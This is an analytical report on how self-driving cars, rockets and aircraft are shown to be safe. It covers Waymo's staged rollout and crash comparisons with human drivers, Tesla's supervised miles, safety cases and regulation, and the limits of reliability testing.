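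The US Space Force required two successful flights of Vulcan, the new rocket from United Launch Alliance (ULA), before certifying it for national security launches. The first, in January 2024, went perfectly. *ULA's Vulcan Wins Certification for National Security Space Launches* reports that on the second, in October, a nozzle fell off one of the two solid boosters strapped to the rocket's sides. The flight counted as a success because the main stage made up for the lost thrust and Vulcan reached its planned orbit. The fault still delayed certification until March 2025.

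By then the government had much more evidence than the two flights. The U.S. Space Force's *US Space Force certifies United Launch Alliance Vulcan* (2025) lists 52 criteria, 18 reviews of subsystem designs and tests, and 114 audits of hardware and software. Vulcan's third flight went as planned. On the fourth, in February 2026, one of four solid boosters malfunctioned, but the main stage again compensated and delivered the military payloads.

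The Space Force stopped using Vulcan for national security launches while ULA investigated. Spaceflight Now's *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket* (2026) put the grounding at nine months. The rocket flew again on 15 November, carrying 40 of Amazon's internet satellites, but failed to reach orbit. Smith (2026), in *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails*, called the flight ULA's first total failure.

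The solid boosters, with improved nozzles, seem to have worked this time. According to ULA's *Vulcan Leo 1 updates* (2026), the main stage produced too little thrust from just after liftoff, and the upper stage could not make up the difference. Novelly reported that ULA's early evidence suggested the cause was an inadequate fuel supply, not the engines.

The loss does not prove that the Space Force certified Vulcan too soon, because if each early flight of a new rocket has a one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in the first five is 41%. The repeated nozzle trouble is stronger evidence against the certification. The reviews were supposed to make up for the short flight record, but a fault that had appeared on a certification flight came back two flights later.

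Counting only successes would have hidden that fault. Vulcan delivered its payload on each of its first four flights, but only two of them went as planned. The agencies' definition of a configuration makes such faults easier to miss, because it covers the main stages but not strap-on boosters. A reviewer therefore has to check how each flight succeeded, including whether the rocket had to use up its spare performance.

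Vulcan has failed once in five flights, so the FAA's 2005 method would put the risk of failure on its next launch at 27%. The Space Force has moved several missions to SpaceX, but it has few other options. Blue Origin's New Glenn, which exploded on its launch pad in May 2026, has not yet made enough flights for military certification. Even before Vulcan's loss, Quilty expected a worldwide shortfall of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030. Some satellite companies have already booked rockets that have never flown.

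## The case for letting self-driving cars earn trust through staged driving

Supporters of staged driving think a developer can widen a car's operational design domain much as a test crew widens an aircraft's flight envelope, adding new streets, higher speeds and worse weather as the car's record grows. Airlines similarly gained longer routes for twin-engine aircraft by first flying shorter ones.

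A fleet in service can also gather evidence that no test before launch could. The FAA's function and reliability flights for an airliner with a new type of engine last at least 300 hours. A car averaging 30 miles per hour would cover 9,000 miles in 300 hours. In the cities where Waymo runs driverless taxis, human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.8 million miles. Engineers would therefore learn almost nothing from a 9,000-mile test about whether their car has fewer of these crashes than human drivers do.

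Delay also does harm, because human drivers keep crashing in the meantime. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This assumes that the cars are already somewhat safer than human drivers when they reach the public, which the early stages have to establish.

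A taxi operator also keeps direct control of its cars after launch, unlike a company that sells its cars to the public. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes on-call engineers who can stop all or part of the fleet at any hour.

### Waymo's stages

Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project. In a new place, its staff first drive the cars by hand. The software then drives with a trained specialist behind the wheel, and the specialist leaves only after a formal review.

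Engineers do much of the preparation on computers. They replay recordings of earlier drives with the new software in control, and test it in thousands of scenarios where a car must brake or swerve suddenly to avoid a crash. Webb and colleagues report that the simulated driving amounts to millions of miles a day. On a closed course, staff check that the real car behaves like the simulated one, for example under hard braking.

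The specialist's interventions also provide evidence. When the specialist takes over, engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise, including how nearby drivers and pedestrians would have reacted. If the simulation ends in a collision, they estimate its severity. Waymo can therefore estimate a crash rate for the software alone while a person is still there to prevent crashes. The estimate depends on a model of how people react, which Webb and colleagues acknowledge is uncertain.

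*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo made its first driverless trip on public roads in 2015. By September 2020 its cars had driven themselves for 20 million miles, but only 74,000 of those, or about 0.4%, were driverless. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix that year. In San Francisco, its first driverless passengers were employees (Waymo, *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay*, 2022).

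The same sequence now takes months. In November 2025 Waymo began removing the specialists in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, at first only for employees' rides, The Robot Report said. Four of the five cities opened to riders in February 2026. Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed in September, for a total of 14 cities, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). In each new city the company compares the cars' driving with an established baseline, and Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) claims that the cars need fewer local adjustments each time.

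Waymo goes back to an earlier stage when it introduces a new vehicle. In July 2026 it was starting to test Hyundai Ioniq 5s with a specialist aboard. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo prepared its software for winter in Denver with training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York. In California, the company also needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to widen its operating area, as it received in November 2025.

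### How Waymo approves a release

Before a major release, Waymo reviews the software against 12 criteria. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, all of them Waymo employees, explain how this works. Each review covers one configuration, for a stated use in stated places. Several criteria concern process, such as whether engineers have finished the hazard analysis, verified the requirements and dealt with known bugs. Others concern how the car will probably drive:

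- For collision avoidance, engineers simulate conflicts that other road users start, and compare the software with a model of an alert, unimpaired human driver.
- They predict a crash rate from real and simulated collisions, sort it by severity, and compare it with human crash rates.
- They collect scenarios with a high potential for injury and track how fast new ones turn up. If new ones still appear often, many more probably remain undiscovered.
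- They also predict how often cars will break traffic rules, stop improperly or get stranded, and compare the results with targets.

Approval can come with limits. Managers can cap the fleet's mileage, divide the miles among cities, exclude conditions such as dense fog, and send the software to a few cars before the rest. Staff then check whether the cars perform as predicted.

Flutter engineers also check their predictions before testing at a higher speed, but they have a physical theory connecting one speed with the next. Waymo has no such theory for getting from a quiet street to a busy junction, so its predictions depend more on whether its engineers have found enough of the dangerous situations.

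A Safety Board of Waymo executives makes the final decision, so the people deciding on a release work for the company that wants to expand. The board weighs all 12 criteria together. Failing one doesn't automatically block a release, although a single event has sometimes done so. Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets and say that industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks. An outsider therefore can't tell how close a release came to rejection.

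Other developers have similar trouble defining "safe enough". *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found no generally effective way to decide when the evidence is sufficient.

### The crash record

Waymo reports its results in rider-only miles, which are miles driven on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers adjusted to the same kind of roads. We calculated the last two columns of the table from Waymo's percentages.

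| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with the federal government. Its researchers compare them with a benchmark based on police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data.

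With only three serious crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report before publication. Two late reports of serious injuries would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to 91%.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, tested Waymo's record with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that self-driving companies filed from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened while the software was not driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm striking a car. That left 736 with usable accounts.

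Companies had to report even scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police. So three researchers read the accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. At least two had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. Counting doubtful cases, 159 incidents qualified, and 64 of them involved Waymo cars with no driver. The researchers could not calculate a rate for other companies because only Waymo had published adequate mileage data.

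Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its injury-crash rate was 81% lower. In two-vehicle crashes, a Waymo rear-ended the other vehicle twice and was rear-ended 13 times.

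Austin was the exception, with 3.60 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 3.48 for human drivers. But Waymo had only two crashes in 555,000 driverless miles there, and human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance, so the result means very little. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and by its own figures its injury-crash rate there was 84% below the benchmark.

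The study is a useful check because the researchers selected the crashes and the benchmark themselves. They still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage, and they describe their sorting of the crashes as subjective.

### Objections to the comparison

Benchmarks for human drivers vary widely. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's is 1.27. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the streets where its cars work and added an estimate of unreported crashes. Waymo's cars still had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by its own figures and about 76% fewer by the institute's.

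Some critics object to using the average driver as the benchmark. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues note that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. They add that a car isn't necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than human drivers do.

Waymo replies that the average shows how its cars change safety on today's roads, and that it uses the stricter model of an alert driver before release. It also cites insurance data over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have fewer claims than average. This answers the complaint that the average includes many older cars, but it does not show how Waymo compares with careful, sober drivers, because nobody has good data on how many miles those drivers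 cover.

Quartz (2026) reported another limit, which is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

Waymo's cars would still show a large reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers if Waymo did not correct for unreported crashes. Drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for these crashes to compensate. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 and the reduction from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, where the reductions are just as large.

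Empty taxis explain part of the fall in injuries, because a crash injures fewer people when nobody is in the car. In the institute's sample, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos were empty. Of the crashes involving an empty Waymo, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was inside. But airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo's crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%.

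Miles driven without passengers could still do harm by adding traffic. At Waymo's injury-crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But if a ride replaces a walk or a bus journey, most of its crash risk is additional.

Crash counts also leave out trouble that doesn't involve a collision. For example, a stopped robotaxi can block a street or delay a fire engine. Waymo counts a crash if another vehicle hits its stopped car. It leaves out crashes that involve no contact with its car, because police data don't include untouched vehicles either. The release criteria cover improper stops and strandings, but the public crash comparison does not.

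Waymo's problems on freeways show why staged driving matters. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company began taking public riders on freeways in late 2025, then paused in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. Waymo recalled thousands of cars and began returning to freeways in late July. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

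A defender of staged driving can say that Waymo and the state narrowed the domain when the evidence worsened, as the FAA did when it shortened the diversion limit for some Boeing 787s. But Waymo had judged its cars ready to return in July, and the state intervened less than four months later. The 271 million miles could not have shown whether the cars were ready, because the comparison covers only surface streets.

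### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla's customers had driven far more miles, about 7 billion by the end of 2025, using Full Self-Driving (Supervised). This system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data.

That goal is an estimate of how much experience the software needs, not how much evidence would prove it safe. Supervised miles are poor proof of safety because they measure the driver and the software together. Suppose the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 10,000 miles, and an attentive driver catches 99 of every 100 mistakes. Together they crash once in a million miles. Software that makes such a mistake only once every 100,000 miles would have the same record with a driver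 who catches nine in ten. Without drivers, the first system would crash ten times as often as the second.

More supervised miles would not distinguish the two, because their crash rates would still be the same. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and may avoid using it where it has frightened them. Tesla could simulate what would have happened after each intervention, as Waymo does when its specialists take over. But it would have to work out which interventions mattered for safety, since an owner may take over just to park or change the route.

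Supervised miles are much better for finding faults. A dangerous situation that arises once in 100 million miles would have come up about 70 times in Tesla's 7 billion supervised miles, giving its engineers examples to work on if they noticed them. Waymo would have encountered it about three times in all its rider-only miles.

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. Its taxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. By August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In September Tesla announced it had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By early November it was carrying riders with no monitor aboard in seven cities in Texas and Florida (IT之家, 2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*).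 San Antonio became the eighth on 9 November (DoNews, 2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi服务落地圣安东尼奥*).

A million miles is too few for a useful comparison with human drivers. At the rate the institute found, human drivers would have about four police-reported crashes over that distance. By Waymo's benchmark, they would have only about a one-in-five chance of a crash with a serious injury, so even if Tesla had no such crashes, that would be weak evidence in its favour.

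### Forecasts of driverless service

Driverless service has mostly arrived later than companies said it would, and on a smaller scale.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo carried some passengers around Phoenix from 2017 and opened driverless rides to the public in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: driverless cars in commercial taxi service in 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, shut down in 2022 |
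| Musk, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| General Motors, 2017: a large driverless taxi service in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022; General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | In March 2022 it had thousands of riders in Arizona and was starting driverless rides for employees in San Francisco |
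| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla opened its first taxi service in 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Musk, July 2025: service for probably half the US population by the end of the year | Tesla had driverless service in eight cities by 9 November 2026 |

Tesla was still making ambitious forecasts in October 2026, when it said customers might receive the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, by the end of the year. Dow (2026) pointed out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would not be able to use it.

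The missed dates are a reason to distrust promises about the next stage, but they do not weaken the crash data from earlier stages. A delay can be a good sign if a company is waiting for evidence. Webb and colleagues write that Waymo postpones a step when its review finds that the cars are not ready, whereas Gulfstream kept testing the G650 after two unexplained rolls.

Tesla's history also shows that the number of supervised miles driven is a poor guide to when a car can drive alone. Musk's forecasts of driverless operation kept failing while his customers' supervised mileage grew into the billions, and Tesla still had to begin its taxi service with an employee in the car.

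## The case for approving self-driving cars before service, as airliners are

Supporters of approval before service object mainly that Waymo's own executives decide when its cars are ready, however carefully the company reviews its software. An airliner's maker has to convince the FAA before the aircraft carries passengers. Supporters can accept that Waymo's cars may already crash less often than human drivers and still object to the company making this decision itself.

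Marco Conner, policy counsel to the road-safety group Families for Safe Streets, made this argument in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, published by Streetsblog USA in June 2026. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, while commercial airlines have almost no passenger deaths. Conner attributes the gap to governance. Aviation regulators require backup systems and independent checks before an aircraft enters service, and investigators use each accident to improve the whole industry. Carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles, and recalls affect tens of millions of vehicles a year.

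The argument is especially strong for driverless cars because a whole fleet runs the same software. If that software drives one car past a stopped school bus, it may do the same in any of thousands of others, whereas a bad human driver is only one driver. Claims Journal reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Aviation catches many shared faults before they hurt anyone, partly because pilots, mechanics and controllers report near misses to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. Robotaxi companies have no equivalent, and they have commercial reasons not to disclose their mistakes.

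Regulators also learned of some faults only after the cars were in service. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. An outside examiner could have staged such scenes on a test track before the cars carried passengers.

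Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a leading advocate of independent safety standards for self-driving cars, wants evidence of rigorous engineering before a car takes any driving test. He thinks a test alone would not be enough. An hour on the road shows that a car has some basic skills, but not whether it will recognise a situation it doesn't understand. For human drivers, the law also sets a minimum age as a rough guarantee of judgement, so a 12-year-old who drives well still can't get a licence. Koopman's engineering evidence would substitute for that age requirement.

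### What would carry over from aviation

Families for Safe Streets would keep the stages of staged driving, from simulation to limited operation on real roads, but a regulator would decide when a company could move to the next one. Its proposal, together with the safety case that Koopman and others recommend, would bring over five parts of the aviation system:

- Independent review, in which someone outside the company has to accept the evidence before full service. Federal law requires no such review of how a car drives.
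- A safety case, which would give the reviewer an argument to examine. Several developers already write one voluntarily.
- Mandatory incident reporting. Companies must already report crashes to NHTSA, but not near misses.
- Independent accident investigation. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, but it chooses which road crashes to examine.
- Authority to ground a fleet. The FAA can stop a whole type from flying. NHTSA can order a recall once it finds a defect, and a state can suspend a permit, as California did to Cruise in 2023.

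The group would also set a numerical standard, which it calls the Gain & Guard Rule. Driverless cars would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average across their operational design domains, and no worse than human drivers in any of them. A company could not use an excellent record on suburban streets to offset a poor one on freeways. Regulators could also suspend a company for persistent traffic violations, even if these had not yet hurt anyone.

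Conner cites Waymo's claim that its cars are roughly eight to 12 times safer than human drivers, a range that includes the tenfold threshold. By the company's figures to June 2026, its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, which would meet the threshold, but 82% fewer injury crashes overall, which would not. The rule would therefore need to define which crashes count. A company also needs many driverless miles to produce a meaningful crash rate, so the rule can't be used to approve its first driverless cars, and the reviewer would have to judge those on other evidence.

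### How a safety case works

The best-known standard for this evidence is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020. Koopman led the early drafting. The standard requires the company to make claims and support them with reasoning and evidence, and it lists many hazards to consider, from dirty sensors to maintenance mistakes. It sets no pass mark for driving and prescribes no particular road test.

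UL 4600 also calls for companies to watch for signs in service that a claim is false. Suppose a safety case assumes that a car will detect pedestrians at least 50 metres away. The company should then record every detection at a shorter distance, even if the car stops in time, because a rising number would undermine the case before anyone was hurt.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and five other claims support it. The first three are that the vehicles drive proficiently in normal conditions, remain safe when something fails, and cope with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. The other two are that Aurora corrects the safety problems it finds and that the company is trustworthy. Engineers divide each claim into narrower ones until they can support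 each one with a test, a calculation or a record.

The following fragment is invented, but it follows the part of such a case that deals with failures.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the main driving computer fails at highway speed, the truck will stop safely on the shoulder. |
| Argument | A second computer with its own power supply will notice the failure and steer the truck off the road. No single hardware fault can disable both. |
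| Evidence | Engineers checked the wiring for shared parts and found none. They switched off the main computer on 300 track runs, and the truck stopped safely each time. |
| Remaining doubt | The track was dry and the shoulder was always clear. The two computers also share some software. |

By the 3/n formula, a backup that has passed 300 test runs without failing could still fail up to 1% of the times it is needed. If the main computer fails once in 10,000 hours, the truck could lose both as often as once in a million hours. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 20 hours a day, would drive a million hours in 250 days. An assessor might reasonably reject the claim on this evidence.

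The company could lower the bound tenfold with 3,000 clean runs, but more runs on the same track would reveal little about wet roads or the shared software. It could also write separate software for the backup, test the backup in rain, and keep the trucks off roads without a usable shoulder. A safety case is useful here because it links each measure to the doubt it addresses.

Aurora said it would not launch driverless trucks until its safety case was complete. At the end of January 2025, it said the case for the Dallas–Houston route was 99% complete, according to Axios' *How safe is safe enough?*. That figure measures how much of the work was finished, not how likely the trucks were to be safe, and the last 1% could include the most important claim. Aurora began driverless deliveries that spring. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because Paccar, the truck's manufacturer,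 was concerned about prototype parts, though Aurora said the observer was not needed. By July 2026 it had 10 routes and planned to have about 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year.

Independent auditors mostly examine the argument and the records behind it. They look for missing hazards, trace selected claims back to the original test results, and check that the tests used the configuration that will enter service. For the fragment above, an auditor would want to see the wiring analysis and the logs of all the track runs, including any that the engineers discarded. Auditors also examine the company's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards, deciding who is responsible and correcting problems.

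Gatik, which carries freight between warehouses and similar sites, hired an outside auditor to validate its safety case. An outside audit is better than the voluntary reports that companies file with NHTSA, some of which Axios compared to marketing brochures. But an auditor the company chooses and pays is less independent than a regulator, and cannot stop a launch.

### What the law requires in late 2026

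| Jurisdiction | Approval before driverless service | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | None for driving ability; makers certify that vehicles meet equipment standards | Congress is considering safety-case bills |
| California | State permits for driverless testing, public use and passenger service | Permits are in use |
| UN Regulation 185 | A national authority approves the automated driving system | A UN forum adopted it in June 2026 |
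| United Kingdom | The government authorises the vehicle, and operators of driverless services need a licence | Parliament passed the law in 2024; the government planned full operation for the second half of 2027 |
| China | National approval of vehicle models, with separate pilots for automated driving | A national pilot runs alongside city rules |

American federal standards deal with equipment such as brakes and lights. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars that no human will drive. These cars would still have to stop within the same distance, but the agency treated whether the software brakes at the right moment as a separate question, according to Inside Global Tech (2026). *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) describes an October proposal for driverless cars that also concerned equipment.

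NHTSA can also act against a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, even if no standard covers it. This power is broad, but the agency generally uses it once the cars are on the road. Morrison, the agency's head, said in *National AV Safety Forum* that no government had yet written standards of driving competence objective enough for US law. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million research partnership to help the agency write its own standards. Officials hope to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

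*The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) explains that the national strategy the Department of Transportation published in September 2026 created no new obligations. The strategy also promotes self-certification abroad. That June, NHTSA had withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary scheme for overseeing driverless cars. Companies had suggested that few of them would join, and safety groups had feared that a voluntary scheme would be too weak.

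NHTSA reviews some unusual designs before they enter commercial service. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, needed an exemption from federal safety standards because its vehicle has no manual controls or mirrors. To grant it, the agency had to find the vehicle at least as safe as one that met the standards. Zoox applied in September 2025 and received permission the following July to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. A company that keeps the steering wheel and mirrors can avoid this review, even if its software drives worse.

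Congress is considering two bills that would require safety cases. One of them, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), would make manufacturers complete a safety case for each version of an automated driving system. Each safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the operational design domain, the hazard analysis, and the company's criteria for acceptable performance. But the manufacturer would give it to NHTSA only on request, and a state could not ban the sale of a system that had one.

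Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to the draft because companies would not have to submit their cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. The objection is sound, because a company could put a new version into service before anyone at NHTSA had read the argument for it, whereas the FAA approves airliners before they enter service.

The other bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers commercial vehicles. It would require manufacturers of driverless trucks to show through a safety case that the trucks are at least as safe as those with human drivers. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May. It was still not law in mid-November, when *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026)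 reported that campaigners wanted the next Congress to start again and that the committee's likely new chair had refused.

California does require permission first. A company needs one permit from the DMV to test without a driver and another to deploy its cars to the public. It also needs authorization from the state's utilities commission before carrying paying passengers. In its application to deploy, the company describes where the cars will operate and how it tested them, and certifies that it considers them safe. The DMV can refuse the application, but it relies heavily on the company's own account.

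The UN rules require more from manufacturers, who must have a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor their cars in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Regulation 185 is for places that approve vehicles before sale, including the EU, the UK and Japan. It should take effect around the start of 2027 under the treaty's usual timetable. The forum also adopted a parallel technical regulation for a wider group of countries. The US delegation supported this regulation, but it will have no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA writes its own rule.

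Neither set of rules gives assessors a single number to apply. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes this about the technical regulation, and a Japanese official who helped lead the work told the forum that both drafts relied more on safety cases and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Two national authorities could therefore reach different conclusions about the same safety case.

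Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is the closest of these laws to the aviation model. Its safety principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher bar than the average driver. The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks rather than assign blame, much as air accident investigators do. A company commits a crime under the Act if it withholds important safety information from the regulator or gives the regulator false information.

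China approves vehicle models before sale. In 2023 its ministries started a pilot in which carmakers and operators apply together to use automated vehicles on selected roads. The industry ministry approved the first two models in December 2025, one for speeds up to 80 kilometres per hour in Beijing and the other for speeds up to 50 kilometres per hour in Chongqing. Both need a driver ready to take over. Driverless taxis operate under city rules.

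### Why the aviation model may not fit

Design approval alone does not explain why airlines are so safe. Most private aircraft in the United States also have type certificates, yet private flying has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. American road traffic has about one death per 2.7 million hours, if the average speed is 30 miles per hour. Airlines also have professional crews, strict maintenance, air traffic control and close supervision. This weakens the case for copying aircraft certification alone, but it supports the reporting, investigation and grounding powers in Conner's proposal, especially for taxi companies that run their own fleets as airlines do.

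Aircraft certification is also slow. The 777X is still awaiting approval more than six years after its first flight, and the FAA deals with only a small number of airliner types, which makers may build for decades. Rivera and Dietrich (2020), in *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, wrote that certification often takes years and costs millions of dollars, while some carmakers were updating their software every couple of weeks. If a regulator took six months to review every version, a company could know how to prevent a certain kind of crash but be unable to release the fix for that long. NHTSA's head has defended self-certification over approval before sale, according to Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*.

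A regulator could review urgent fixes faster, or let the company approve minor changes itself. But letting the company do this would bring back some of the self-approval that approval before service was meant to end. Such delegation failed even in aviation, with the 737 MAX, and a car regulator would find delegation hard to avoid because most people who understand self-driving systems work for the companies that build them.

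### Learned software in aircraft

Self-driving cars rely on neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of writing out all the rules. The aircraft software standard DO-178C is poorly suited to these networks. Developers can trace the few lines of code that run a network to a requirement, but the network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can say which of them make it recognise a cyclist. Testing the network on a single picture might run every line of code without showing how it would respond to the next picture.

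Rivera and Dietrich wrote that in 2020 most developers of learning systems for aircraft planned to train the software, freeze it, test it heavily and certify that version. A frozen network can produce the same output for the same picture every time, but engineers still can't test every picture. They would also have to certify the software again after retraining it.

Engineers can also add a simpler program that monitors the learned one and takes over if its commands become unsafe, then concentrate their strictest checks on the monitor. For example, if a vision system can't confirm that an unprepared landing site is safe, the monitor can send the aircraft to a known runway. This would be harder on a street. A simple monitor can stop a car before it hits a solid object, but to tell whether a child is about to step off the kerb, it would need much the same learned perception it was supposed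 to check.

Regulators have already certified aircraft that can fly without a pilot's help, but in much simpler settings than roads, where a car may have to predict what a crowd of pedestrians will do. In 2020 the FAA approved Garmin's Autoland, which can land a small aircraft at an airport in its database if the pilot becomes incapacitated. In 2023 China's aviation regulator gave a type certificate to the EHang EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft with no pilot on board. It follows preset routes while staff supervise from the ground.

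In 2024 the FAA published a roadmap for assuring the safety of artificial intelligence. It distinguishes systems that engineers train and then freeze from those that keep learning in service, and recommends introducing the technology gradually, starting where the risk is low. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, so an applicant could not use it to certify a neural network.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed more detailed guidance in November 2025. Developers would define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the network on data they had kept separate. They would then check that it still performs properly on the aircraft's computer. Much of this would be useful for cars, but the proposal covers only systems that assist people or work alongside them. The agency left more independent systems,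 the closest equivalent to a driverless taxi, for later. The UN's car rules already cover fully driverless vehicles, but under them assessors judge a safety case, and the rules don't provide the method that aviation regulators are still looking for.

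## How many miles would show that a self-driving car is safe

Since nobody can yet certify a neural network from its design alone, assessors might hope to judge a car by how far it has driven safely. The required distance is longer for rarer accidents, and very long for fatal crashes.

### Waiting for one failure in 10 billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered what testers can learn by running a program and watching for failures. They used a typical aircraft requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000. Even then, a single failure would be a poor basis for estimating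 a rate.

Fixing faults during testing and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, A1, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The trend implied that each fault was about four times rarer than the one before. To meet the aircraft requirement at ten inputs a second, engineers would need to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

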